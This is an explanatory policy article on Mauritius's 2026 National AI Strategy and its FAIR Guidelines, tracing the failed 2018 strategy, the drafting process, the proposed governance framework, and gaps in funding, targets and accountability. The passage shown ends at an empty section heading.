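# Mauritius's 2026 National AI Strategy and its FAIR Guidelines

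## From the first AI strategy of 2018 to the drafting of the second

Mauritius's National AI Strategy, "AI for Mauritius", sets out the government's aims and priorities for artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation launched it in Phoenix, central Mauritius, on 9 April 2026. The ministry issued the FAIR Guidelines (Fairness, Accountability, Inclusiveness and Integrity, and Responsibility) the same day, as a companion document on how organisations should design, run and retire AI systems. The ministry's AI Unit, which coordinates the strategy's implementation, led the work, with technical and strategic support from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026). The strategy is the country's second, and the government carried out little of the first, which dates from 2018.

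Reports differ on whether the launch took place on 9 or 10 April. iAfrica, a news site, and Focus Gaming News' *Mauritius AI strategy signals shift in betting and gaming compliance* date it to 10 April. UNDP placed the ceremony on 9 April but published its account on the 10th, which is probably how the later date got into the press. The Mauritius AI Unit's *Public AI Documents*, a page that carries the unit's name but sits outside the government's web domain, also gives 9 April.

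Sources also give different periods for the strategy. The AI Unit's page labels the document "2025–2030", while iAfrica and TechCabal's *Mauritius' new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional* use 2025–2029. In the document itself, the Government of Mauritius' *National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, the ministry describes a strategy for "2025 to 2029 and beyond". That wording matches the government's two wider plans, which both run from 2025 to 2029, so 2025–2029 has better support. The match also explains why the period of a strategy published in April 2026 starts in 2025.

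### The country and its regulators

Mauritius is an island republic in the Indian Ocean with about 1.3 million people. The *BTI 2026 Country Report Mauritius* (2026), a political and economic assessment by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, puts output per head at about $31,000, adjusted for local prices. At independence in 1968, sugar covered almost all the cultivated land and made up most exports. Manufacturing and tourism grew in the 1970s and 1980s, and an offshore financial centre followed in the 1990s. Bertelsmann Stiftung now describes the economy as upper-middle-income and reliant on international financial services. Information and communications technology contributed 5.6% of GDP in 2024 and employed 34,500 people, according to the Economic Development Board's *Budget 2025-2026* (2025).

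Finance is more important to Mauritius than either of those figures indicates. Four days after the launch, the AI specialist Kwet Ng said in an interview that financial services make up 13% of GDP (Sivaramen 2026, *Before AI Shapes Mauritius*). Many of the sector's clients are European funds and companies that must already follow European rules on data and AI, so the reputation of Mauritian rules abroad affects its business. Ng has proposed an AI law for Mauritius and speaks as an advocate for one.

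The central bank, the Bank of Mauritius, supervises the financial sector together with the Financial Services Commission, which covers financial business outside banking. Both can authorise regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision before having to meet the full set of rules. The accountancy firm PwC traces those authorisations to the Finance Act 2021. The Information and Communication Technologies Authority regulates telecommunications.

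Mauritius has no statute specifically on AI, but two general laws apply to it. The Data Protection Act 2017 governs how organisations handle personal data. Ng describes it as aligned with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. It has a provision on automated decisions, but according to Ng, the provision gives no guidance on what counts as an adequate explanation to the person affected. The second law, the *Cybersecurity and Cybercrime Act 2021*, set up a National Cybersecurity Committee and a legal framework for cybercrime. Afriwise's *The Cybersecurity and Cybercrime Act 2021* adds that the act replaced a 2003 computer misuse law and established a national emergency response team, CERT-MU, to coordinate the response to attacks.

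Mauritian officials often turn to the Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, for an outside view. Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December 2025, found errors in the scores and rankings, and replaced it in January 2026. In the corrected version, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank Mauritius 67th of 195 countries, two places behind South Africa and one ahead of Kenya, and second in sub-Saharan Africa. The withdrawn figures still circulate. The Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV, for example, reported that Mauritius ranked 71st, behind both Kenya and South Africa.

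The index has six parts, each with a score out of 100. Set beside South Africa and Kenya, the countries closest to it in the sub-Saharan ranking, Mauritius has an uneven profile:

| Part of the index | Mauritius | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 65.50 | 43.00 | 69.00 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 76.58 | 70.63 |
| AI infrastructure | 48.72 | 60.05 | 39.17 |
| Public sector adoption | 65.63 | 64.93 | 62.14 |
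| Development and diffusion | 38.52 | 37.28 | 35.48 |
| Resilience | 36.76 | 40.81 | 70.74 |

In the strategy, the Government of Mauritius cites the index as evidence of comparatively strong governance and digital infrastructure. This is fair by African standards, since South Africa is the only African country with a higher infrastructure score. The government also concedes that Mauritius has little advanced AI research, few specialist AI firms and few experts, and the low score for development and diffusion supports this. The government says less about the lowest score, resilience, which Iida and colleagues define as how a government manages the social, economic and environmental strains of AI and watches for new risks to safety and security.

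Mauritius ranked 45th of 172 countries and first in Africa in the 2020 edition of Oxford Insights' AI readiness index, according to *How is Africa Faring in the AI Readiness Index?*, an article on Africa.com. By 2024 it was 69th in the world and second in Africa, according to *Mauritius Establishes Inter-Ministerial Committee to Drive Digital Strategy* (Quenum, 2025). The French Treasury puts it first that year, but only among sub-Saharan countries. Comparisons across years need care because Oxford Insights rebuilt the index for 2025 to measure how far a government can harness AI for the public's benefit, rather than how ready it is to use AI in public services. The drop since 2020 is large enough to be meaningful, but the gain of two places between 2024 and 2025 is too small.

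### Strategies, guidelines and risk

A national AI strategy is a policy paper in which a government sets out what it wants AI to do for the country. It typically lists priority sectors and the state's plans for skills, data, computing power and rules. It is not a law, so nobody can sue a ministry for falling short of it, and a company that ignores it commits no offence. It takes effect only through other instruments, chiefly budgets, purchasing decisions and new legislation, so readers look for sums of money, deadlines and the name of whoever must deliver. The Mauritian government describes its strategy as offering "strategic direction rather than technical prescription", and leaves later decisions on legislation open.

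Guidelines are narrower and describe the conduct their issuer recommends. Non-binding guidelines create no legal duty and carry no penalty, so an organisation may depart from them as long as it obeys existing law. They can still shape behaviour. For example, a government department may write them into a contract with a supplier, and the contract then obliges the supplier to follow them.

Under risk-based governance, the amount of checking a system receives depends on the harm it could do. A chatbot that tells citizens when an office opens needs little more than a test and someone to correct its mistakes. If a ministry used software to decide who receives a disability benefit, the software would also need checks for bias, records of how it reached each decision, a person with the power to overrule it, and a route of appeal. This approach appeals to small states because regulators with few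 specialists can spend their time on the systems that could do the most harm. It is difficult to apply because someone has to judge the risk before anyone has seen the system at work, and that is often the organisation that wants to use it.

Risk-based governance can be law or advice. The European Union made it law in the AI Act, which bans some uses and places legal duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems. In his foreword to the 2026 strategy, Avinash Ramtohul, the minister responsible, calls the Mauritian approach "hybrid and risk-proportionate" and gives a leading role to existing sector regulators.

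### The strategy of 2018

Mauritius published its first AI strategy in November 2018. A Working Group on AI met seven times over a month, according to *Mauritius AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) catalogue of national AI policies. The group was one of three that reported to a steering committee under the Secretary to the Cabinet, the head of the civil service. The committee was responsible for ensuring that specific budget measures were carried out. The finance ministry provided administrative support, and the Economic Development Board, the state's investment-promotion agency, acted as secretariat and wrote the strategy.

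Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a summary on a site that tracks digital policy, lists the problems that the working group behind the 2018 strategy hoped AI would ease: falling productivity, an ageing and shrinking population, and moderate growth. The group wanted short-term pilot projects to prove that AI could pay, and expected AI to become a pillar of the economy later. It chose six sectors (agriculture, health, financial technology, transport, manufacturing and the ocean economy) and analysed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in each. The Commonwealth's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* lists ethics among the strategy's areas of focus, alongside skills, incentives and international alliances.

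The working group proposed a ten-member Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council, drawn from government, business and international experts. The council would steer the projects, monitor their social and economic effects, and define a roadmap with the Economic Development Board.

Oxford Insights called the Mauritian approach "fantastic" in 2020 and pointed out that no other African country had yet published an AI strategy. But little happened in Mauritius itself. The OECD's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), a second and fuller entry in the same catalogue, attributes this to the lack of a robust implementation plan, dedicated funding and a clear way of holding anyone to account. According to the same entry, the council "was never fully institutionalized". Ng writes that the council never received statutory authority and that this resulted in seven years without enforceable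 governance.

These defects made each other worse. The working group had left the roadmap to the council, so when the council was not set up, there was no roadmap and no body responsible for writing one. The group was temporary, and the agency that did the drafting had no authority over the ministries of health, agriculture or transport, whose work the strategy was supposed to change.

The OECD's account comes at least partly from officials who were preparing the strategy's replacement. Mauritius's national contact point added both entries on 9 July 2025, eight months after a change of government, and OECD analysts updated them later. The entries also contradict each other, since one records that the strategy had been evaluated but the results not published, and the other that it had not been evaluated. Still, the main finding is hard to dispute, because Ng reaches it independently and the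 council's absence is documented.

Some weaker measures did follow. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Mauritius* records a 2020 framework for testing new technology in the public sector. Companies had to offer a basic working version of a product so that a public body could judge its usefulness at little cost. The next measure was the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council. In remarks published by Zawya, Deepak Balgobin, the minister at the time, listed the promulgation of the council's bill and the 2021 cybercrime act among the year's achievements. The council started work in 2022.

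The OECD treats this body as a broader evolution of the AI council in its entry *Mauritius AI Council* (2025). The entry quotes the council's legal objects, which are to advise the government on policy for emerging technologies, their adoption and the conditions they need to flourish; to promote their use; and to help introduce "ready-made" solutions that could boost the economy. None of the objects mentions AI, which the OECD elsewhere describes as part of the council's unofficial mandate. The council did not take up the 2018 recommendations, partly because they called for large resources and cooperation between many sectors. It was unlikely to supply either, because it had to cover all emerging technologies and its duties were mostly advisory.

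The OECD's criticism concerned what became of the 2018 strategy, whereas Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, criticised its content. In *Decoding Mauritius' National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Hadebe and Chetty (2025) found the strategy sound on productivity and innovation but thin on rights, inclusion and the environment. They asked for compulsory human rights impact assessments, attention to gender and disability in skills training, and standard measures of AI's ecological footprint, and warned that without such changes the strategy could entrench existing inequalities. A strategy with these changes would still have needed the same money and the same council. The critique came out while the government was preparing a new strategy, and the FAIR Guidelines, which the ministry later paired with that strategy, deal with fairness and inclusion at length.

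### A new government and a digital blueprint

The general election of 10 November 2024 created a political opening for a second strategy. The opposition Alliance du Changement (Alliance for Change), led by the former prime minister Navin Ramgoolam, won 62.6% of the vote and all 60 directly elected seats, removing a party that had governed since 2014.

State control over digital communications had been an issue in the campaign. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, leaked recordings of officials' telephone calls, including the prime minister's, spread on social media shortly before the vote. On 1 November the telecommunications regulator issued a regulation to suspend access to social media, and business, civil society and the opposition objected. A year earlier the same regulator had ordered every mobile phone user to re-register their SIM card, which the Supreme Court struck down in December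 2024. The incoming government therefore had reason to emphasise trust when presenting its digital plans, and the forewords to the 2026 strategy use the word repeatedly.

Ramtohul took charge of the ministry that November. In January 2025 the new cabinet set out its plans in the Government Programme 2025–2029. According to allAfrica, the cabinet promised to turn Mauritius into a "Hi-Tech Intelligent Island", with a national AI strategy as a key component, along with a digital identity for every citizen and amendments to the cybercrime act.

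The ministry filled in the detail on 26 May 2025 with the Digital Transformation Blueprint, the government's digital plan for 2025 to 2029. DLA Piper Africa's *A Blueprint For Mauritius*, a law-firm briefing, describes its structure. Four pillars state the aims:

- modern digital infrastructure;
- digital skills for everyone;
- innovation and private-sector growth;
- a sustainable digital future.

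Five enablers are meant to make the pillars possible: shared digital systems for public services, legal reform, institutional governance, cybersecurity, and data governance and AI.

Under the fifth enabler, the ministry promised a national AI strategy aimed at economic growth and efficiency, an AI Unit to bring AI into every national digital project, and a National AI Policy on ethical development and use. In May 2025, then, it planned to cover growth and ethics in separate documents. The strategy and guidelines it launched in April 2026 follow roughly the same division.

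The Blueprint also contained a long list of legal reforms. The government undertook to realign the Data Protection Act with European law, which suggests that it thought the existing alignment had slipped. The Blueprint also proposed a Freedom of Information Act, a revision of the constitutional right to privacy and a review of the cybercrime act. These changes would affect any organisation that uses AI on personal data and, unlike a strategy, would be legally binding.

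The ministry quickly began organising the Blueprint's delivery. Two days after the release, UNDP, which had supported the drafting, held a workshop with about 80 people from ministries, business, universities and civil society. According to UNDP's *Supporting Digital Transformation in Mauritius* (2025), experts presented early results from an assessment of the country's digital readiness and offered help with a practical roadmap. The June budget confirmed that the ministry would have an AI Unit and set aside 25 million rupees, a little over half a million US dollars, to equip ministries with AI tools. Quenum reported that a committee of several ministries first met on 26 August to coordinate the Blueprint's delivery.

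By the time the strategy launched, the Blueprint had produced 84 projects. Ramtohul told a forum at the US Embassy that officials tracked them on a dashboard open to ministers, senior civil servants and the prime minister, and that the AI strategy would follow the same approach. Bizweek's *AI readiness is a precursor to any strategic plan or roadmap* paraphrases him as saying that he did not intend the strategy to be "another dormant policy paper". A dashboard addresses the lack of accountability, one of the three failings the OECD found in the earlier strategy, but only within government, since Ramtohul listed only ministers and officials as having access.

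### Who wrote the second strategy

The Government of Mauritius says the 2026 strategy "gives effect" to the Blueprint's fifth enabler. Five AI working groups under the ministry did the preparatory work, whereas in 2018 a single group had covered everything in a month. The five groups covered governance and ethics; automation and predictive analytics in government; research and innovation; capacity building and public awareness; and flagship projects.

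A core team oversaw the five groups. It was chaired by Kevin Ramkaloan, chief executive of Business Mauritius, the association that represents the country's employers in talks with the state. Ramkaloan writes in a foreword that the team and its groups included people from government, business, universities and civil society, and calls the strategy "co-constructed". Much of the strategy concerns what companies should do with AI, and they are more likely to use a plan that business helped to write. But choosing Ramkaloan also gave a leading role to the representative of firms whose use of AI the state may one day want to restrain. The ministry kept responsibility for the final document, so his post alone is little evidence of how far business shaped the result.

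UNDP ran its own consultations using a method it calls the AI Landscape Assessment, which examines how ready a country is to adopt AI and extend its use responsibly. Its March report (UNDP, 2026) lists the participants: energy and infrastructure companies, telecoms operators, technology suppliers, universities, small firms and start-ups, the health, financial and education sectors, two public economic agencies, the AI Unit, and the managers of the InfoHighway, the platform through which government departments exchange data. The list includes many suppliers and large users of AI but no trade union, consumer group or data protection authority. UNDP's later account of the launch mentions civil society among those consulted but does not name any organisation.

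Participants stressed data, computing capacity and talent, in keeping with their backgrounds. They said that Mauritian universities produce plenty of technology graduates, but that employers need more people with applied skills in machine learning and data science. They advised building on the InfoHighway and settling the rules for sharing data. In the talks with the energy and infrastructure sectors, participants raised the need for enough computing capacity and for facilities dense enough to run AI. UNDP suggested aligning any expansion with national energy planning. Start-ups wanted places to experiment and incentives for investors.

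The order of events in early 2026 is not entirely clear. Prime Minister Ramgoolam dated his foreword 13 February, but in a report on 13 March UNDP still wrote of supporting the strategy's "formulation" and of consultations that would feed into it. Either the text remained open for some weeks after he signed, or UNDP was late in reporting meetings that had already ended. The government credits UNDP's recommendations with strengthening the document and mentions its sign-off, which fits both readings. The launch came 27 days after the UNDP report. In the report, UNDP also named two further pieces of work that the 2018 strategy never had, a roadmap for implementation and an investment map to guide spending.

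## What the 2026 strategy sets out to do

The Government of Mauritius aims to make the country a trusted regional leader in responsible and inclusive AI "by 2029 and beyond", and to make AI a new pillar of the economy. The strategy divides this work into six "dimensions": digital infrastructure, innovation, AI literacy and skills, governance, adoption by the public and private sectors, and international collaboration. It also lists six priorities, five pillars and six objectives, which partly overlap with the dimensions. The dimensions are the best guide to the plan because each has its own chapter. Literacy and skills fill 13 of the 72 pages, more than twice as many as governance.

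### Infrastructure and innovation

Alka Bhatia, UNDP's representative in Mauritius, writes in a foreword that only 5% of African AI innovators have enough computing power. The Government of Mauritius proposes a shared national facility with clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. Universities and small firms would receive GPU time and "AI credits" to spend on computing. A "sovereign cloud" (online computing under national control) would serve government projects, researchers and companies.

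The government also plans to send the most power-hungry work to GPUs on existing cloud systems, to reduce electricity demand in Mauritius. This conflicts with its wish for sovereignty if foreign companies own those systems. The government does not specify which data or tasks must stay in the country.

Water is a physical limit as well as electricity. The AI specialist Kwet Ng told Sivaramen that large data centres need a lot of energy and water, that both are scarce in Mauritius, and that using domestic water for cooling would cause social problems during droughts. To address the energy demand, the government proposes efficient data centres that run on renewable power. The strategy includes no plan for cooling water and mentions water only as something that AI could help to manage. In November 2026, during a water crisis, the political party Fron Militan Progresis held a workshop on AI. According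 to Le Mauricien's *L’intelligence Artificielle*, the party's commission on sustainable development questioned the environmental impact of the AI City that the government wants to build at Côte-d'Or.

The Government of Mauritius proposes "sectoral data spaces", secure collections of data that developers could use to build AI for health, finance, tourism, the environment, energy and agriculture. An open data platform would publish other government datasets. For sensitive records, the government suggests techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without pooling the data. The government judges that Mauritius has enough data for targeted public uses and that the main obstacles are inconsistent standards, systems that cannot exchange information, and weak governance.

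The legal and policy basis for this is less settled than the text implies. The government writes that it "has established" a National Data Strategy, but in August 2026 Ramtohul, the minister responsible for AI, was still speaking of "advancing" a National Data Governance Strategy (Mauritius Times, *We cannot purchase our way into becoming an AI nation*, 2026). The government also places open data under a Freedom of Information Act, which the Digital Transformation Blueprint had only proposed the year before.

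The main proposal for innovation is to extend regulatory sandboxes beyond finance. Ng points out that the Financial Services Commission and the Bank of Mauritius already run innovation labs where financial firms can test products. The Government of Mauritius wants similar arrangements for healthcare, agriculture, tourism and public services. It would add "experimental zones", where a system could run in a real hospital, port or road network under monitoring before any national roll-out. Officials would then use the results to revise regulations, certification and the rules for government purchasing, because the government intends to develop its AI rules gradually, from experience.

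The rest of the innovation programme consists of places and money:

- an AI Technology Park, with smaller regional parks connected to it;
- Centres of Excellence under the ministry, in fields such as health, financial services, agriculture, climate resilience, cybersecurity and the creative industries;
- regional and mobile "Fab Labs", workshops with robotics kits and 3D printers, some of which would travel to remote areas;
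- incubators and accelerators for start-ups;
- a national AI Innovation Fund to pay for prototypes, turn research into products and help promising companies sell abroad.

### Literacy for nine groups

The Government of Mauritius treats AI literacy as a civic skill comparable to reading or numeracy. Its programme, AI for All and Inclusion (AI4AI), divides the population into nine groups: pre-primary, primary and secondary pupils; vocational trainees; university students; learners with special educational needs; working adults; non-working adults; and policy-makers. The programme covers teachers as well as learners in the educational groups.

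The content varies by group. Small children would meet AI through play and storytelling, while secondary pupils would try creative coding and debate ethics. Vocational trainees would learn to use AI for tasks such as predicting when a machine needs maintenance. Learners with special needs would use AI as an assistive technology. In the non-working group, retirees and carers would learn everyday use and online safety. Universities would have to include "mandatory AI modules", which is firmer wording than the strategy usually uses.

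All nine groups would follow a curriculum with four parts: an introduction to AI, prompt engineering (the skill of writing instructions for an AI system), the use of AI tools, and ethics. Each part would have foundational, intermediate and advanced levels. An online portal and a mobile app would carry the lessons, and radio, print and travelling facilitators would reach people without a good internet connection. Learners could earn certificates from accredited institutions.

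Mauritius lacks specialists, and teaching basic AI literacy will not produce them. Ng told Sivaramen that technical talent is the country's "binding constraint", and that regulators, universities, start-ups and large companies must all recruit from the same small technology workforce, which is also losing people to emigration. The government proposes faster work permits, tax benefits, relocation help and an AI fellowship for foreign experts, as well as scholarships, internships and a national skills programme for Mauritians. The strategy covers these measures in a single page. Ng wants universities to focus on three to five research fields in which Mauritius could earn an international reputation, such as AI for tropical environments or Indian Ocean languages, but the strategy does not choose a similar short list.

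### The governance framework

In the governance chapter, the Government of Mauritius compares four approaches to regulating AI. The European Union takes a horizontal approach, with one comprehensive law for all sectors. China takes a vertical approach, with separate rules for particular technologies. The United States has a decentralised approach based on voluntary standards, and the United Kingdom applies flexible principles. Mauritius associates the European model with rights and common rules, the Chinese with state control and speed, the American with minimal regulation, and the British with adaptability.

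The strategy gives no evidence of how well any of the four has worked. It lists Singapore and India among the countries whose experience it drew on, but doesn't describe either country's experience. Singapore would have been a useful comparison because it is also a small island state with an international financial centre.

Based on this comparison, the government recommends a "hybrid, principles-based and risk-proportionate" framework. "Hybrid" means combining the European attention to rights with British flexibility, "principles-based" means that general values come before detailed rules, and "risk-proportionate" means risk-based. The government advises against "immediately enacting a single, rigid AI Act". Existing sector regulators would issue guidelines and codes of practice for their own fields, and a National AI Council would coordinate them. The government's examples of these regulators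 are the Financial Services Commission, the Bank of Mauritius, the Higher Education Commission, the Information and Communication Technologies Authority and the Data Protection Commissioner.

In practice the framework is closer to the British model than the word "hybrid" implies. In a speech at the University of Mauritius two weeks after the launch, Ramtohul said that Mauritius had chosen a British-style framework of principles over the stricter European one, according to *National AI Strategy and Digital Transformation* (2026), a summary of the speech. The framework takes from the European model a concern for rights, but not the legal duties that make those rights enforceable against the makers and users of AI.

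The five regulators cover finance, universities, telecommunications and personal data. The government also wants AI in hospitals, traffic control and crime prevention, but names no regulator for these areas. It is unclear what would "empower" the five, because the government does not say whether its "core enabling framework" would include a statute. A regulator can issue guidance under its existing powers, but it needs statutory authority to impose new duties or fines.

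#### Whether to legislate now

One argument for waiting to pass a detailed AI law is that AI changes quickly, so the law might fit it badly within a few years. The other is limited capacity. The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation's *FAIR Guidelines for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Mauritius as an economy with limited administrative capacity and warns against "premature or overly rigid regulation". A regulator with only a handful of specialists would probably enforce a complex act badly.

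Ng disagrees, mainly on commercial grounds. He argued to Sivaramen that Mauritian companies with European clients must comply with the EU's AI Act whatever Mauritius decides, so a compatible domestic law would help them. Investors also want to know who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Without a Mauritian law, he said, foreign companies can deploy AI in the country with no local AI obligations. Chetan Baboolall, the leader of the opposition, told the November workshop that a small country can pass an AI law much more easily than Europe could, and he dismissed the strategy as largely an "effet d'annonce", a publicity exercise, Le Mauricien reported.

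Ng and the government are closer on timing than this suggests. Ng accepts that a law enacted overnight, with no technical staff or guidance, would be worse than no law. He would create an AI regulator and introduce its duties in stages, starting with banned practices and transparency in the first year and adding checks on high-risk systems in the second and third. But the government wants to gain experience before it legislates, whereas Ng thinks a law should come first because it would bring in the staff and money to build expertise. The seven years without enforceable governance after the 2018 strategy support Ng's view, although that strategy also lacked the funding any regulator would need.

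Liability is the hardest problem to leave to guidelines. In his April speech, Ramtohul gave the example of an AI system that misreads a heart trace and harms a patient. Existing law does not make clear whether the doctor, operator, manufacturer or government would be responsible, according to *National AI Strategy and Digital Transformation*. The minister also said the current legal definition of AI as software written by individuals is out of date, now that AI can produce AI. A health authority could tell hospitals to keep records and have a doctor check each result, but only Parliament or the courts can decide who pays compensation.

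In early July 2026, responding to concerns from the MP Manoj Seeburn, Ramtohul said he was consulting the Attorney General to define an AI law by 2027, with the FAIR principles as the basis for governance in all sectors (allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026)). This is consistent with the strategy, in which the government rejected only an immediate act.

#### The National AI Council

The 2026 strategy describes the proposed National AI Council as the "central coordinating authority" and lists it as "to be constituted". It does not specify the council's membership, legal basis, powers, budget or starting date. The 2018 strategy was more specific about membership, proposing a council of ten and describing where the members would come from. The new strategy also does not mention the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council, which the OECD regards as the successor to the council proposed in 2018, so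 it is unclear how the two bodies would divide their work.

Coordination among sector regulators depends on the new council. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers, for example, must satisfy both the Bank of Mauritius and the Data Protection Commissioner. If the two gave different advice on what the bank should explain to a rejected applicant, the ministry could try to reconcile it, but a regulator might hesitate to take direction from a ministry that also promotes AI. A council with members from the regulators might have more authority, if the government gave it the power to settle such disagreements.

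#### Nine ethical pillars

The governance chapter also contains nine "ethical pillars". The government drew them from guidance by the Financial Services Commission and the Higher Education Commission. The companion FAIR Guidelines have their own list of four values. The Government of Mauritius does not explain in the strategy how the two lists relate, but the ministry's definitions of the FAIR values allow a rough match:

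| Ethical pillar | What the strategy asks for | Closest FAIR value |
|---|---|---|
| Legality and purpose limitation | A lawful, specific and proportionate purpose | Inclusiveness and Integrity |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure that AI is in use, documents describing the model, and an explanation of how it decides | Accountability |
| Human oversight and accountability | Human control, and clarity about who answers for the outcome | Accountability |
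| Fairness and non-discrimination | Tests for bias, and representative data | Fairness |
| Privacy and data minimisation | Collection of necessary data only, with identities removed or masked | Inclusiveness and Integrity |
| Security and resilience | Protection against manipulation and cyberattack | Inclusiveness and Integrity |
| Auditability and traceability | Logs of training data, model versions, prompts and outputs | Responsibility |
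| Inclusivity and accessibility | Respect for users' languages, cultures and disabilities | Inclusiveness and Integrity |
| Public engagement and redress | Ways to complain, and public involvement in design and oversight | Accountability |

An organisation that followed the nine pillars would meet most of what the four values require. Some of the pillars are more practical than the values, because an engineer can act on an instruction to log prompts and outputs more easily than on a general appeal to responsibility. But under the FAIR value of Responsibility, the Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation also expects organisations to monitor a system's performance after launch, consider its long-term effects and withdraw it if the risks become unacceptable. None of the nine pillars requires organisations to withdraw a system.

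According to the government's summary, the Financial Services Commission's guidance includes environmental sustainability as a principle, but it is missing from the nine pillars.

#### Who is to do what

The governance chapter closes with a table of responsibilities, the nearest thing in the strategy to a work plan:

| Domain | Lead authority | Actions | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CERT-MU and the National Cybersecurity Committee | Write plans for AI-related incidents; hold exercises in each sector | Annual |
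| Data protection | Data Protection Commissioner | Publish templates for assessing privacy risks; run audits; advise on data breaches | Annual |
| AI governance | The ministry and the National AI Council (to be constituted) | Write purchasing guidelines that cover ethics; pilot sandboxes; keep registers of models and datasets | "Bi-annual" |
| Skills and culture | Civil Service College and Higher Education Commission | Train legal, technical and purchasing staff; set norms for disclosing AI use | Annual |
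| International cooperation | Foreign ministry and the ministry | Align with African Union, OECD and UNESCO principles; negotiate agreements | "Bi-annual" |

Several of these actions would be useful. A register of models could show which public bodies use AI and for what purpose, although the Government of Mauritius does not say whether the public could see it. Purchasing guidelines could influence suppliers without a new law.

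The framework depends on the Financial Services Commission, the Bank of Mauritius and the telecommunications authority, but the table lists no tasks for them, so they have no deadline for issuing codes of practice. The review column uses the term "bi-annual", which can mean twice a year or every two years. The government names no body to carry out the reviews and does not promise to publish them.

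### Adoption at home and partnerships abroad

The adoption chapter covers both the public and private sectors in its title, but deals almost entirely with government. The Government of Mauritius wants AI to automate paperwork, improve searches on official websites, support policy decisions and answer citizens' questions in several languages. It presents eight uses in more detail:

- traffic signals that adjust to congestion;
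- management of waste, water, air quality and agriculture;
- analysis of crime patterns, including drug trafficking;
- detection of financial fraud;
- legal assistants;
- personalised learning and matching of people to jobs;
- a chatbot in KOREK!, the government's app for public services;
- earlier diagnosis and triage in healthcare.

The strategy presents companies mainly as partners or as beneficiaries of sandboxes and shared computing. Of the eight uses, only fraud detection is aimed chiefly at private firms. The strategy gives a hotel or textile manufacturer little guidance on how to begin using AI or what help to expect from the state.

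The proposals also differ greatly in risk. A badly timed traffic light causes delay, while a faulty crime prediction could repeatedly send police to the wrong neighbourhood. The government acknowledges this in a later chapter, saying that AI in justice and public safety should support human decisions and remain under strict human oversight. It lists "predictive prevention" as a benefit of crime analysis in the adoption chapter and says there that AI for public safety should fully respect privacy and human rights, but it does not explain what that would mean for the police.

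The government plans closer ties with the European Union, Singapore and India, and wants money and expertise from the World Bank, the African Development Bank and UN agencies. It also proposes an Indian Ocean research network, an annual African AI summit in Mauritius, and common standards and certification developed with the African Union. A cross-border sandbox would let start-ups test products in several African and Indian Ocean markets.

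The regional sandbox could address a weakness, because the home market is too small to sustain many AI companies. It would be difficult to arrange, because Mauritian regulators cannot suspend another country's rules, so each participating government would have to agree to the tests, the safeguards and the handling of data. The government's own table of challenges lists "low operationalisation" of the agreements that Mauritius has already signed, meaning that it has done little with them.

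### How firm the plan is

The Government of Mauritius states at the start that the strategy "does not mandate specific technologies, projects or vendors". Before the chapter of illustrative uses, it warns more strongly that these "do not constitute commitments, mandates or implementation decisions". The examples include wearable devices that raise an alarm in cases of domestic violence. The government defers decisions about who will own all such projects, what resources they will get and in what order they will proceed.

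The wording elsewhere is also cautious. Mauritius "will need to" establish shared computing, "needs to" deploy Fab Labs and "wishes to" establish Centres of Excellence. The government's clearest commitment is that DIVA, the planned virtual assistant, "will be present in every government mobile service", though DIVA later appears as an "opportunity" under the KOREK! chatbot.

The strategy contains no costs. It gives no size for the Innovation Fund and no cost estimates for the computing facility or the technology park. Funding for the literacy programme is a "shared responsibility" of the state, business and other partners, with no shares specified. Money for AI comes through the annual budgets. For example, EDB Mauritius' *Budget Measures 2025/26* (2025) lists a programme under the ministry for start-ups that use AI. Omitting costs is normal because a strategy cannot authorise spending, but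 without them readers cannot judge whether the state could afford the whole programme.

The strategy sets no numerical targets for delivery either. The government promises universal access to AI literacy without stating how many people should complete a course, or by when. By contrast, an earlier government's Digital Mauritius 2030 plan aimed to bring AI into half of all public services, according to Ng. In the August interview with Mauritius Times, Ramtohul offered a single test of success: whether technology had made dealings with the state "demonstrably easier, faster and more transparent". Officials could measure that through waiting times and complaints, but they would need figures from before the changes, and the strategy gives none.

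The strategy's only overall date is 2029, and the words "and beyond" make it less firm. The literacy programme has three phases (pilots and teacher training, national expansion, and evaluation), but none has a start or end date. The AI Unit coordinates the strategy, the ministry oversees the Centres of Excellence, and the governance table assigns responsibility for five areas of work. The strategy puts no one in charge of the computing facility, the technology park, the Innovation Fund, the Fab Labs or the fellowship.

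The strategy covers a comprehensive range of subjects, but it is not a roadmap in the usual sense because it gives no order in which to do things. UNDP called it a "comprehensive roadmap" at the launch and said that UNDP's own method helps countries develop "clear, actionable implementation roadmaps", but it had planned the implementation roadmap as separate work.

The government never mentions the 2018 strategy in the new one, although its short history of Mauritian computing goes back to 1971. As written, the new strategy also lacks the robust implementation plan and dedicated funding that the OECD found missing from the earlier one. It does improve on accountability. Mauritius now has an AI Unit inside a ministry instead of the temporary working group it had in 2018, and the governance table names some of those responsible. The ministry also shares the lead on AI governance with the future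 council, so, unlike in 2018, a ministry is responsible for the work even if the government never sets up the council.

A strategy this loose can reasonably be defended, because AI prices and capabilities change quickly and a detailed five-year purchasing plan might have been obsolete within a year. Leaving the figures to yearly budgets lets ministers adjust. But nobody outside government can tell from the strategy whether it is late or failing. Ng told Sivaramen that Mauritius should name the officers responsible, publish progress against targets every quarter and attach budget consequences to non-delivery. The strategy meets none of these conditions. In July, Veemal Gungadin, chief executive of the telecoms operator Mauritius Telecom, said AI would become an economic pillar if the country built the infrastructure, trained people and created trust, but that a declaration would not be enough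 (Mauritius Times' *AI will not become an economic pillar because we declare it* (2026)).

### Research ICT Africa's demands as a test

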